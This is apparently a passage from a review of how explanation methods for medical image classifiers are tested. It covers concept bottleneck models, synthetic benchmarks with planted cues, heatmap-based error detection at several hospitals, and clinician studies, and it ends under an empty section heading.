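A concept model can classify accurately even when its concept names are meaningless. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts in a model for classifying everyday photographs with random strings of letters, and it still got more than 85% of images right. Its concept stage and final stage were both linear, so together they amounted to a single weighted sum of the image features, and the choice of concepts hardly mattered. Tapli and colleagues recommend testing every such model with irrelevant concepts. If accuracy stays the same, the model's accuracy is no evidence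 that the original concepts explain its predictions.

### Auditing an expert's corrections

A radiologist can fix a wrong concept in a bottleneck model and get a better diagnosis, which developers often present as the model's main benefit. However, fixing only some of the wrong concepts can make the prediction worse. The last stage learned from predicted concepts, including wrong ones, so two errors may cancel out until the radiologist fixes one of them.

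Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often correcting only some of a model's concepts increases its error, using photographs of birds and models with 50 concepts each. They trained the models to do well once all the concepts were correct. Even so, in 91.2% of the orders in which they corrected the concepts, the average error at some point rose above its level with no corrections, although the increases were small. A training penalty for harmful corrections reduced this to 51.4%. Harm was more common when the concepts left out more of the information needed for the task.

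Less harm seems like an improvement, but a model that ignores every correction causes no harm at all. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore count the benefits as well:

error after correction = error before + harm − useful gain

Here, error is the model's loss, which rises as the model gives the true diagnosis a lower probability. Suppose a model's corrections cause 2 units of harm and 5 of gain. If the model responded half as strongly, harm might fall to 1, but gain might also fall to 2.5, and the corrections would then reduce the error by 1.5 units instead of 3.

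Lai and colleagues found this pattern in breast ultrasound. A radiologist and a sonographer labelled six features of each lesion, such as its shape and margin, and a senior reader settled their disagreements. The researchers compared models trained to do well after an average correction with models trained to do well after the worst correction. Both started from the same uncorrected prediction. The table shows how training for the worst correction changed the results when the training and test images came from the same collection.

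| Collection | Harm avoided | Useful gain lost | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private250** | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| **BUSI647** | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| **BUS-BRA** | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.034 |

In all 21 combinations of training and test collections, the models trained for the worst case reduced harm but reduced useful gain by more. The combinations share data and models, so the 21 results are not independent. The models also predicted the concepts poorly. A separate test on 146 cases had results in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive.

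In the same audit, Lai and colleagues took bird-image models trained without the penalty that Verghese and colleagues introduced, and scaled down their responses to corrections, typically to about 13% of the original size. The largest harm was then about the same as with the penalty, and the predictions were better. Much of the penalty's apparent safety may therefore come from making the model respond less to the expert. This matters as much as accuracy does for an explanation, because if correcting "spiculated margin" barely affects the diagnosis, that concept explains little of it.

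### When the tests disagree

These tests often give conflicting results, which might suggest that none of them measures faithfulness. RAD-DINO responded most specifically to swapped radiographs but least to covered boxes. Some radiographs had several boxes, but that doesn't explain the result, because covering the box changed only 7.4% of RAD-DINO's answers on radiographs with just one.

One possibility is that RAD-DINO uses evidence outside the box, such as a device or the overall appearance of the lungs, which a swap replaces but covering the box does not. Another is that it answers yes by default. It answered yes to 77% of the questions when given only noise, and every correct answer in the occlusion test was yes, so hiding the evidence might leave its answer unchanged. The three vision-language models answered no to noise, so their default would instead make them look more dependent on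 the box. Repeating the occlusion test with the model's numerical scores would help, because a score can fall without changing the answer.

Some disagreement is inevitable because the tests measure different things. Suppose a classifier relies only on the drain, and a radiograph shows both the drain and the air. One heatmap correctly marks the drain and another wrongly marks the air.

| Test | Heatmap on the drain | Heatmap on the air |
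|---|---|---|
| **Overlap with the outline of the air** | Low | High |
| **Weight randomization** | Pass | Pass, if the map depends on the weights at all |
| **Opposite-label swap** | Answer often changes | Same result, since the swap doesn't involve the heatmap |
| **Covering the marked area** | Score falls sharply | Score barely changes |
| **Covering and retraining** | Accuracy may hold, because the air is still visible | Accuracy may hold, because the drain is still visible |

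In this example, covering the marked area is the only test that favours the correct heatmap. This test would also fail if the classifier could use either the air or the drain, since hiding one would leave the other. An evaluator who suspects this can cover the air alone, the drain alone, and then both. If the score falls only when both are hidden, the classifier can use either one, and a heatmap that marks just one is incomplete.

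The objection is stronger when tests of the same property disagree, as the three removal tests did in the brain tumour study by Akter and colleagues. Explanation methods also conflict with each other. Chapagai and colleagues compared how strongly maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP concentrated on the chest. LIME and SHAP are two other ways of estimating how much each part of an image contributes to a score. For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.62, but Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both (0.08 to 0.22). At least one of the methods must be locating the evidence poorly, but the agreement between LIME and SHAP doesn't prove that they are right.

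An evaluator who picks the most favourable test after seeing the results could make almost any heatmap look faithful. Choosing the main test and its control region in advance prevents this. Also reporting the other tests shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of test.

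## Testing explanations on images where the answer is built in

Evaluators can avoid some of these conflicts by making images whose relevant feature they know. They can generate whole images with a program, insert lesions into real scans, or plant an artificial cue in the training images so that the model learns to rely on it.

| Construction | What the evaluator knows | What the evaluator still has to test |
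|---|---|---|
| **Fully synthetic images** | Every feature, and often the rule for the correct answer | Whether the model learned that rule |
| **Lesions inserted into real scans** | Where each lesion is | Whether the model uses the lesion, and which part of it |
| **Cues planted in training** | Where the cue is and how closely it follows the diagnosis | How strongly the model relies on the cue |

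With an inserted lesion, the evaluator knows only where the disease is. A planted cue can also reveal much of what the model uses, because the evaluator can add the cue to new images and count how often the model's answer changes. Lago and colleagues describe a stricter check, which applies the explanation method to a model simple enough to read, such as a decision tree. The evaluator then knows the whole computation, but a method that works on a decision tree may still fail on a deep network.

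### Lesions inserted into brain scans

In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added artificial lesions to brain MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults. They smoothed random noise into blobs and kept the very round and the very irregular ones. They added three to five blobs of one type to each slice, as bright spots resembling a common sign of ageing in the brain. A VGG-16 network then classified the lesions as round or irregular. Every slice contained lesions because the correct explanation for "healthy" would be hard to define.

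If a slice had n lesion pixels, a heatmap's score was the share of its n hottest pixels that fell on lesions, which is both the precision and the recall. The networks were more than 90% accurate, except for those with the least training on the task. But on 2,371 slices that all the networks classified correctly, scores varied widely for every heatmap method, with individual heatmaps ranging from very good to very poor.

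The scoring may account for some of this variation. All the lesions in a slice have the same shape, so a network could base its output on just one. Suppose a slice has four lesions of 100 pixels each and the network uses only one of them. A heatmap that ranks this lesion highest and healthy tissue next would score 100 / 400, or 0.25, even though it correctly shows the lesion that the network used.

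The network may also have a reason to use healthy tissue. The brightness of an inserted lesion depends partly on the tissue underneath, so a network could use the surroundings to separate the lesion's brightness from the tissue's. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*: it is unrelated to the answer but improves the prediction by removing noise. Oliveira and colleagues treat heat on suppressors as an error because the tissue contains no information about the type of lesion, but that heat would correctly describe what the network uses.

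Smoothed noise doesn't look much like real disease. Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, 2026) therefore trained generative models to draw a lesion inside a chosen box on a healthy brain scan, leaving every pixel outside the box unchanged. The improvement is only partial so far, because the models learned from the same kind of artificial lesion and some of their outputs looked more like missing tissue than a lesion. Wilming and colleagues have not yet used the images to score explanation methods.

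Inserting a finding also produces a pair of images, one with the finding and one without, which can show whether a model responds to it at all. *RoentMod* adds a finding to a normal chest radiograph and measures how a classifier's scores change for several conditions. If adding one finding sharply raises the score for another that is absent, the classifier may have learned that the two tend to occur together. The researchers first had to discard images that readers judged unrealistic or that contained an unintended finding.

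### The framework from FDA researchers

Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration used fully synthetic mammograms to demonstrate their framework for evaluating explanations. Its four criteria are consistency, plausibility, fidelity (their term for faithfulness) and usefulness. A consistent explanation stays similar after small changes to the image, such as noise or a slight rotation. A useful one helps a clinician do the task better or faster.

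Developers would report the results on a scorecard. One part gives the measurements, and the other describes the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures and how the developers validated it. The framework is not FDA policy, and it sets no pass marks because suitable ones would depend on the application.

The case study used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with one lesion. The researchers had trained a detection network on lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breasts, where it reached a perfect AUROC. They tested it on 5 mm lesions to make the task harder. They compared two heatmap methods related to Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network in turn and measures how much each contributes to the output. Eigen CAM finds the dominant pattern in the network's activations, regardless of the output.

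The heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers rotated the images or lowered the simulated radiation dose, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM matched the lesion locations significantly better than Eigen CAM. It also did better on fidelity, since hiding the hottest region of its heatmaps reduced the network's accuracy, but doing the same with Eigen CAM did not. The researchers did not test usefulness, which requires clinicians.

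Synthetic mammograms remove disagreement between radiologists about where a lesion is, but they don't show why the network produced its output. The network might use the lesion's edge, its brightness or its contrast with nearby tissue. Overlap with the lesion therefore still measures plausibility, though against a better reference label. Fidelity needs separate tests, and these are no easier to interpret on synthetic images. In one example, hiding the region that was hottest in the heatmap changed the heatmap greatly but left the network's prediction the same. Lago and colleagues take this as a sign of higher fidelity, but an unchanged prediction could equally mean that the network didn't need the region.

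The proposed order of the tests is also a problem. A method must pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before clinicians assess its usefulness. This saves clinicians' time, but the plausibility test could eliminate a method whose heatmaps correctly show that a classifier relies on chest drains. Lago and colleagues give a similar example, in which a heatmap marks patient information in the background of an image. They recommend evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a method to pass one before it is tested on the other.

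### Synthetic nodules with a known rule

*FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the rule for the correct answer. Its program draws abstract shapes resembling lung nodules from six attributes: roundness, spiculation, edge sharpness, size, intensity and internal structure. A formula converts the attributes into a class from 1 to 5, and the program produces a mask for each attribute marking the area that shows it. One part of the formula combines roundness and internal structure. If a nodule has no internal structure, an oval shape adds 2 points and a round shape subtracts 2. If it has internal structure, the effect is reversed.

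An evaluator can redraw the same nodule with one attribute changed and check whether the model's output changes by the right amount. Raising spiculation from its minimum to its maximum increased the output of one model, HierViT, by an average of 1.63, close to the correct 1.4. But the five models tested learned the effect of roundness properly only for nodules without internal structure. With 1,800 training images, they still placed 95% to 100% of test nodules within one class of the correct one, so the mistake was hard to detect from accuracy alone.

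Good concept scores didn't guarantee that a model had learned the rule either. The reported figures imply that a concept bottleneck model trained on 100 images had an average accuracy of about 87% on the attributes but an accuracy of only 48% on the class.

HierViT also produces a heatmap for each attribute. These heatmaps mostly followed the general outline of the nodule and matched the attribute masks poorly. They might have looked plausible on a real scan whose only annotation was an outline of the whole nodule.

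### Synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models

*Measuring What Matters* applies the same approach to concept bottleneck models, using two non-medical tasks. In one, a model sorts pictures of robots into two invented types using body parts, such as pointed or flat feet. In the other, the model checks whether a Sudoku board is valid, using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The researchers can vary the rule connecting concepts to the answer, how common and how finely defined the concepts are, the image resolution, errors and gaps in the labels, and who corrects the concepts.

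The table shows the accuracy of a standard bottleneck model on the robots. An ordinary network without concepts was 88% accurate.

| Concepts used by the model | No corrections | Every uncertain concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **Those in the true rule** | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| **Those visible in a limited sample** | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| **The same limited list, labelled by an AI model** | 71.9% | 53.6% |

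The limited sample included only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Even with every concept on the list corrected, the model was right on 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest, because corrections can't supply a concept missing from the list. Three other designs, which pass extra image information to the final stage, also did not beat the ordinary network when they used this list.

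With labels from an AI model, accurate corrections made the tested model perform much worse. To find out why, the researchers replaced the tested model's concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though none of the answers changed, so the original scores must have been leaking information beyond those answers. With real radiographs, an evaluator might be unable to tell whether corrections failed because of leakage or an incomplete list of concepts.

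Average concept accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much corrections help. A simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model's achieved only 11%, because its errors were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correcting.

In the Sudoku task, models could leave difficult boards to a human but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. The standard bottleneck handled 80% of boards without help at high resolution and 59% at low resolution. Each concept detector was only a few percentage points less accurate at low resolution, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. A diagnosis that requires many findings to all be correct could be just as sensitive to small errors.

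### Planting a cue that the model learns to use

None of these benchmarks forces a model to rely on a particular feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did so by adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They used radiographs of hands and knees, as well as photographs of dogs. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to another class and counted how many switched to the cue's class. Networks counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched. The team compared them with normal networks, for which fewer than 10% did.

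If a network relies on the tag, a good heatmap should mark it. But a method that marks the tag whether or not the network relies on it would also pass this test, so the normal networks are needed as a control. The table shows the structural similarity between the heatmaps for tagged hand radiographs and an ideal map that marks only the tag. Two random images usually score well below 0.1.

| Heatmap method | Network relies on the tag | Normal network |
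|---|---|---|
| **Input gradient** | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| **SmoothGrad** | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| **Guided backpropagation** | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag, but they marked it nearly as much when the network did not use it. Guided backpropagation looks best when judged only on networks that rely on the tag, but it also gave the strongest false alarms. None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on the blurred background.

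Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method based on concept activation vectors. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the results for the two kinds of network were statistically indistinguishable. Testing clinical concepts is therefore unlikely to reveal that a classifier relies on chest drains unless "chest drain" is one of the concepts tested.

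In one study, 200 participants judged whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been told about possible cues did not clearly reject classifiers that relied on a planted cue, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected these classifiers, giving a median rating of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that explanations often do contain substantial information about reliance on a cue, but in forms that people often can't perceive.

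### Heat on a cue is not enough

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined the false alarms in more detail with photographs of cats and dogs. One group of networks learned from images in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. For a second group, half the dogs and half the cats had one, so the watermark contained no information about the animal. A third group saw no watermarks in training. The first group's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common in both animals, which shows that these networks used the watermark as a clue.

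The five heatmap methods they tested, which did not include Grad-CAM, nevertheless gave similar results for all three groups. The watermarked area typically received about twice the average heat. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, but whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge filter, which doesn't use a network.

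A heatmap that highlights an uninformative watermark may be correct, because the watermark can still affect the network's output. In networks trained without watermarks, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats in the test images had one. But only the first group of networks had learned to treat the watermark as evidence of a dog, and the heatmaps barely reflected this difference. An evaluator who had studied only that group would have concluded that the methods worked.

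The same caution applies to planted cues in chest radiographs, which *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) used to test whether interpretable models can reveal spurious correlations. In a later test of this kind, *Attri-Net* (2024) reports that 74.7% of the pixels in a planted tag were among the top 10% in its model's overall explanation for an enlarged heart, compared with about 10% expected from a random map. After the developers guided the model away from the tag, the figure dropped to 0.2%. The explanation had changed, but adding the tag to new radiographs would test more directly whether the diagnosis still depended on it.

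A planted cue can also reverse the judgement of which explanation is better. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) describes adding a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels to the centre of 90% of the diseased radiographs in a pneumonia dataset. *DeCoDEx* (2024) uses the same dot to test counterfactual explanations, which are edited versions of an image that show what would change the classifier's answer. The baseline method mostly edited the dot, while the new method left the dot alone and edited the signs of disease. A radiologist would probably prefer the new method's edits, but if the classifier relied on the dot, the baseline's edits were more faithful to how the classifier reached its answer.

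In practice, models often rely only partly on a shortcut, so it also helps to vary the strength of the cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes training separate classifiers with coloured blocks planted in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of each class's training photographs. The more the classifiers relied on the blocks, the less importance the tested explanation method gave to real concepts, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two collections of photographs. This is better evidence than a single bright heatmap because the explanation has to change along with the model.

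### Whether the results apply to real images

The best method on constructed images may not be the best on real ones, since a method that finds a hospital tag might miss a thin catheter. In the brain MRI benchmark, the Deconvolution method did considerably worse when the network had first learned from everyday photographs than when it had first learned from brain scans. The methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested could detect a tag but not a blur. If small changes like these affect the results, a ranking from one benchmark is weak evidence of how methods will perform on chest radiographs, which contain overlapping diseases, devices and normal anatomy.

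But a poor result on an easy case is still informative. A bright tag that almost determines the answer should be much easier to detect than a subtle cue that nobody suspects. If a method gives similar heatmaps whether or not the network uses the tag, a hospital has little reason to trust it with a harder problem. *Measuring What Matters* presents its benchmarks as tools for diagnosing models, not ranking them, and argues that a finding should carry over when a real task shares the mechanism behind it. Incomplete concept lists and leakage aren't specific to robots, so those findings probably apply to radiology.

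When an explanation fails such a test, the evaluator first has to rule out the test's design as the cause. A coarse heatmap can't trace a small tag, and a score that penalises heat on suppressors may reject a faithful map. Oliveira and colleagues see real images with expert labels as a valuable complement to constructed ones, but not a replacement, because experts can overlook a feature that a model has correctly learned to use.

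An evaluator could copy chest drains from real radiographs into others that have none. One classifier would train on images in which 90% of patients with a pneumothorax and 10% of the others have a drain, and another on images in which half of each group have one. The evaluator would add and remove drains to confirm that only the first classifier relies on them, then compare the two classifiers' heatmaps on the same test images. A useful explanation method should put clearly more heat on the drain for the first classifier. Success would support using the method to check for reliance on drains, but would be much weaker evidence that it could reveal a cue nobody had thought to plant.

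## Whether agreement with radiologists reveals errors or helps readers

Hospitals display heatmaps beside a classifier's predictions largely so that doctors will notice when a prediction is wrong. This can work only if heatmaps for wrong predictions look different from heatmaps for correct ones, and if doctors spot the difference and act on it. A high hit rate or IoU doesn't show that either condition holds. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps differ, using radiographs from three sites, and other researchers have run controlled studies of how clinicians respond to heatmaps.

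### Anatomical enrichment

When a hospital starts using a classifier, nobody has outlined the disease on its new radiographs, so software can't compare a heatmap with an outline. Chapagai and colleagues therefore scored heatmaps in a way that needs no radiologist. A separate network finds the lungs and heart on each radiograph, and the researchers draw a region around them that covers the chest. *Anatomical enrichment* measures how strongly the heat concentrates in this region:

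enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

Suppose the region covers 50% of a radiograph and contains 80% of the heat. Enrichment is then 0.80 / 0.50, or 1.6, which is typical of the DenseNet-121 in the study. Evenly spread heat would give 1, and heat entirely inside the region would give 2, the maximum for this radiograph. Dividing by the region's size allows a comparison between hospitals that frame the chest differently, because evenly spread heat still gives 1 if another hospital crops its images so that the chest fills 70% of them.

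Enrichment is a much weaker test than overlap with a lesion. Radiologists' outlines of disease lie almost entirely inside the chest region, but so do healthy lung tissue and the inner end of a chest drain, so a heatmap on the wrong lung can have the same enrichment as one on the disease. Low enrichment can still reveal that a heatmap marks the image border or a text label.

### 303,768 decisions at three sites

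Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH ChestX-ray14. They tested both on 21,834 other radiographs from that collection, 720 from Stanford (the CheXlocalize images) and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi (the VinDr-CXR test set). Each model checked the NIH and Hanoi radiographs for 12 findings and the Stanford ones for eight, which made 303,768 decisions per model, counting each pairing of a radiograph with a finding as one decision.

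The main analysis covered flags, the decisions in which a model reported a finding as present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so a warning sign would have been valuable. The researchers fixed three hypotheses in advance:

- Heatmaps for the same finding become less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Wrong flags have less concentrated heatmaps than correct flags.
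- Adding enrichment to the model's confidence makes it easier to detect wrong decisions at a new hospital.

They measured confidence by how far a score was from the model's cut-off and by whether the model scored a radiograph and its mirror image similarly. They measured error detection with the AUROC for ranking correct flags above wrong ones, where guessing would again score 0.5.

| Model | Site | AUROC of enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment to confidence |
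|---|---|---|---|
| **DenseNet-121** | NIH | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| **DenseNet-121** | Stanford | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| **DenseNet-121** | Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| **Vision transformer** | NIH | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| **Vision transformer** | Stanford | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| **Vision transformer** | Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to chance in every setting except the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. Distance from the cut-off, which requires no extra computation, scored between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding enrichment to confidence never raised the score by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

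The results supported the prediction about new hospitals somewhat better. The DenseNet-121's heatmaps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's heatmaps shifted in both directions. A hospital could use such shifts to notice that its images differ from the training data, but the shifts don't show whether the model's decisions have become less reliable.

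Even in Hanoi, where enrichment performed best, it was less useful than confidence for filtering out wrong flags. There, 56.6% of the DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment raised the share of wrong flags slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

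### Why the relationship reversed

At NIH, among DenseNet-121 flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps (higher enrichment) were slightly more likely to be wrong. An error detector fitted there therefore treated high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with high enrichment were more likely to be correct, so the same detector adjusted its scores in the wrong direction. LIME and SHAP shifted in the same direction as Grad-CAM, which suggests that the heatmap method did not cause the change. Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi corrected the sign, but the gain was only 0.009 and could have been due to chance.

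The mix of findings probably accounts for much of the reversal. Suppose heatmaps for an enlarged heart are always concentrated and heatmaps for pleural thickening are always diffuse, whether the flag is right or wrong. At a hospital where most enlarged-heart flags are correct and most pleural-thickening flags are wrong, concentrated heatmaps will seem to indicate correct flags. At a hospital with the opposite pattern, they will seem to indicate errors.

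The results for individual findings support this explanation. For the DenseNet-121, enrichment beat chance in only three of 20 combinations of finding and site, while distance from the cut-off did so in 14. For the transformer, enrichment beat chance in none of 23 combinations, and distance from the cut-off did so in 18. The researchers added this analysis after the planned ones, and many of the groups were small. Label errors may also have contributed, because some "wrong" flags at NIH are probably real findings that the reports didn't mention.

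Enrichment was more informative about missed findings. When the DenseNet-121 missed a finding, its heatmap was usually more concentrated than when it correctly reported nothing. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these misses as cases where the evidence was strong but fell just short of the cut-off, and the score already shows this. Fitting the detector with labels from the new hospital produced gains of 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four external tests, but Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use such labels to reset the cut-offs. With the cut-offs from NIH, the DenseNet-121 detected fewer than 1% of edema cases at Stanford, although it still ranked them well (AUROC 0.83).

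### How a class activation map restates the score

For networks such as DenseNet-121, the sum of the map can't be a second opinion on the prediction, because it follows from the score. The network's last step averages the strength of each learned pattern over the grid, multiplies each average by a weight and adds a constant, called the bias:

class score = bias + sum over patterns of (weight × average strength)

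This is the raw score, before the network converts it to a probability. A class activation map adds up the same products of weight and strength, but separately for each cell, as Grad-CAM does. Averaging the patterns before adding them gives the same total as adding them before averaging. Therefore:

sum of the map over all cells = number of cells × (class score − bias)

The table shows two radiographs with a grid of only four cells and a bias of −1.

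| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiograph A** | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| **Radiograph B** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

Both maps add up to 8, so both scores are 8 / 4 − 1 = 1. A doctor who knows the score and the bias learns nothing more from the total heat. Grad-CAM removes the negative values and the usual rescaling then hides the total, so the formula no longer holds for the displayed map, but these steps only discard information.

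The score does not determine where the heat lies. Radiographs A and B could have the same score even if the heat lay on the air of a pneumothorax in A and on a drain in B. Location could therefore have helped to detect errors. In the study, the enrichment of flags was almost unrelated to confidence, but it was still little help in telling whether a flag was correct. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for a finding, and this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. The transformer has no such averaging step, so the formula doesn't apply to it, but its enrichment was no more useful.

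The study tested only one summary of each heatmap, so a stricter measure might do better. It also included no readers, and a radiologist might notice something in a heatmap that enrichment doesn't capture.

### Overlap as a sign of a correct diagnosis

Overlap with the finding itself is a stricter measure. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, tested this on VinDr-CXR, using boxes on which at least two of three readers agreed. They used Integrated Gradients to make 1,528 heatmaps for three networks. This method adds up each pixel's influence as the image changes from blank to complete.

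Even for correct predictions, the share of heat inside the boxes was at most 15.3% for any network, so a reviewer who rejected every prediction with low overlap would reject many correct ones.

High overlap did not mean the diagnosis was right either. When a network named the wrong finding, its heatmap still put more heat on real abnormalities than expected by chance. If a network labels a patch of fibrosis as "infiltration", for example, a heatmap on the patch will look convincing although the diagnosis is wrong. Zain and colleagues also sorted missed findings into "attentive" misses, where the heatmap concentrated on the finding, and "blind" misses, where it did not. For one network, 51.4% of misses were attentive, including every missed case of cardiomegaly. The heart's size and position make the cardiomegaly result less surprising.

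Zain and colleagues conclude that reviewers should not treat overlap as evidence of a correct diagnosis. Their results come from one dataset with coarse boxes, their method of selecting heatmaps excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, and one of the three networks narrowly failed the weight randomization test. But *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* also describes a case in which an AI system's heatmap overlapped a cancer, although the system gave a probability of only 0.087. Of the human readers, 62.9% identified the cancer.

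Some researchers report the opposite. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* reports that heatmaps for bone tumours missed the relevant area when the model was wrong, but it shows only a few representative examples, which can't establish how often this happens. Better evidence supports a weaker link. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), the CheXlocalize team found that heatmaps located findings better when the classifier was more confident. Overlap may therefore be somewhat higher on average for correct predictions, but an evaluator would have to show that it adds information beyond the classifier's confidence, which is available without a radiologist's outline.

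### Clinicians shown a biased model

Heatmaps might help a doctor who knows what disease looks like, even if software can't use them to detect errors. A fair test compares readers who see only the AI's prediction with readers who see both the prediction and the explanation. Without the prediction-only group, any benefit of the prediction would be credited to the explanation. The test also needs to include cases in which the AI is wrong, with results for those cases reported separately.

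Clinicians often follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

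The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect against such errors. The 457 participants, who were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read case histories with chest radiographs and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing the patient's breathing failure. They saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from a model deliberately biased, for example, to predict pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from their unaided accuracy of 73%.

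| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and the difference could have been chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This interval is compatible with a modest benefit but not with a full recovery.

The biased model's heatmaps revealed the fault by marking irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. They would have scored low for agreement with radiologists, and in this case that score would have been a correct warning. The clinicians saw the same heatmaps and mostly didn't act on them, perhaps partly because many weren't looking for this kind of fault. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants didn't know that an AI model could be systematically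 biased. The participants also weren't radiologists, who might have recognised more quickly that bone density was irrelevant.

### Heatmaps compared with predictions alone

Other careful studies have also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and only eight had a low risk of bias.

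In one of those eight, by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that readers changed because of it became wrong. Carlile and colleagues gave predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps to 45 emergency physicians during routine work on suspected COVID-19 pneumonia, and the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

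Ud Din and colleagues' count of 23 out of 34 studies with a positive effect on decisions overstates the case for explanations. It seems to include the neurosurgeon study, where nearly all the improvement came from the prediction rather than the explanation. Clinicians' opinions of explanations were also more favourable than their performance with them. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, but only two of six studies found that they made clinicians safer when the AI was wrong.

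A heatmap can also reduce readers' accuracy. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers and students, first alone, then with a heatmap and finally with the AI's answer. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heatmap, then rose to 72% after the answer. A heatmap without an answer is hard to interpret, because the marked area might be the AI's evidence for a fracture or for normal bone. After seeing the heatmap, students changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers (23.5% against 14.3%). The AI was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and many participants viewed the images on phones, so the effect may be a different size in a hospital.

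Failing to mark a cancer can also harm readers' performance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when AI prompts missed a cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked less at those cancers. A heatmap with low recall could plausibly draw attention away from disease in the same way, although the prompts were not explanations.

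### Studies in which heatmaps helped

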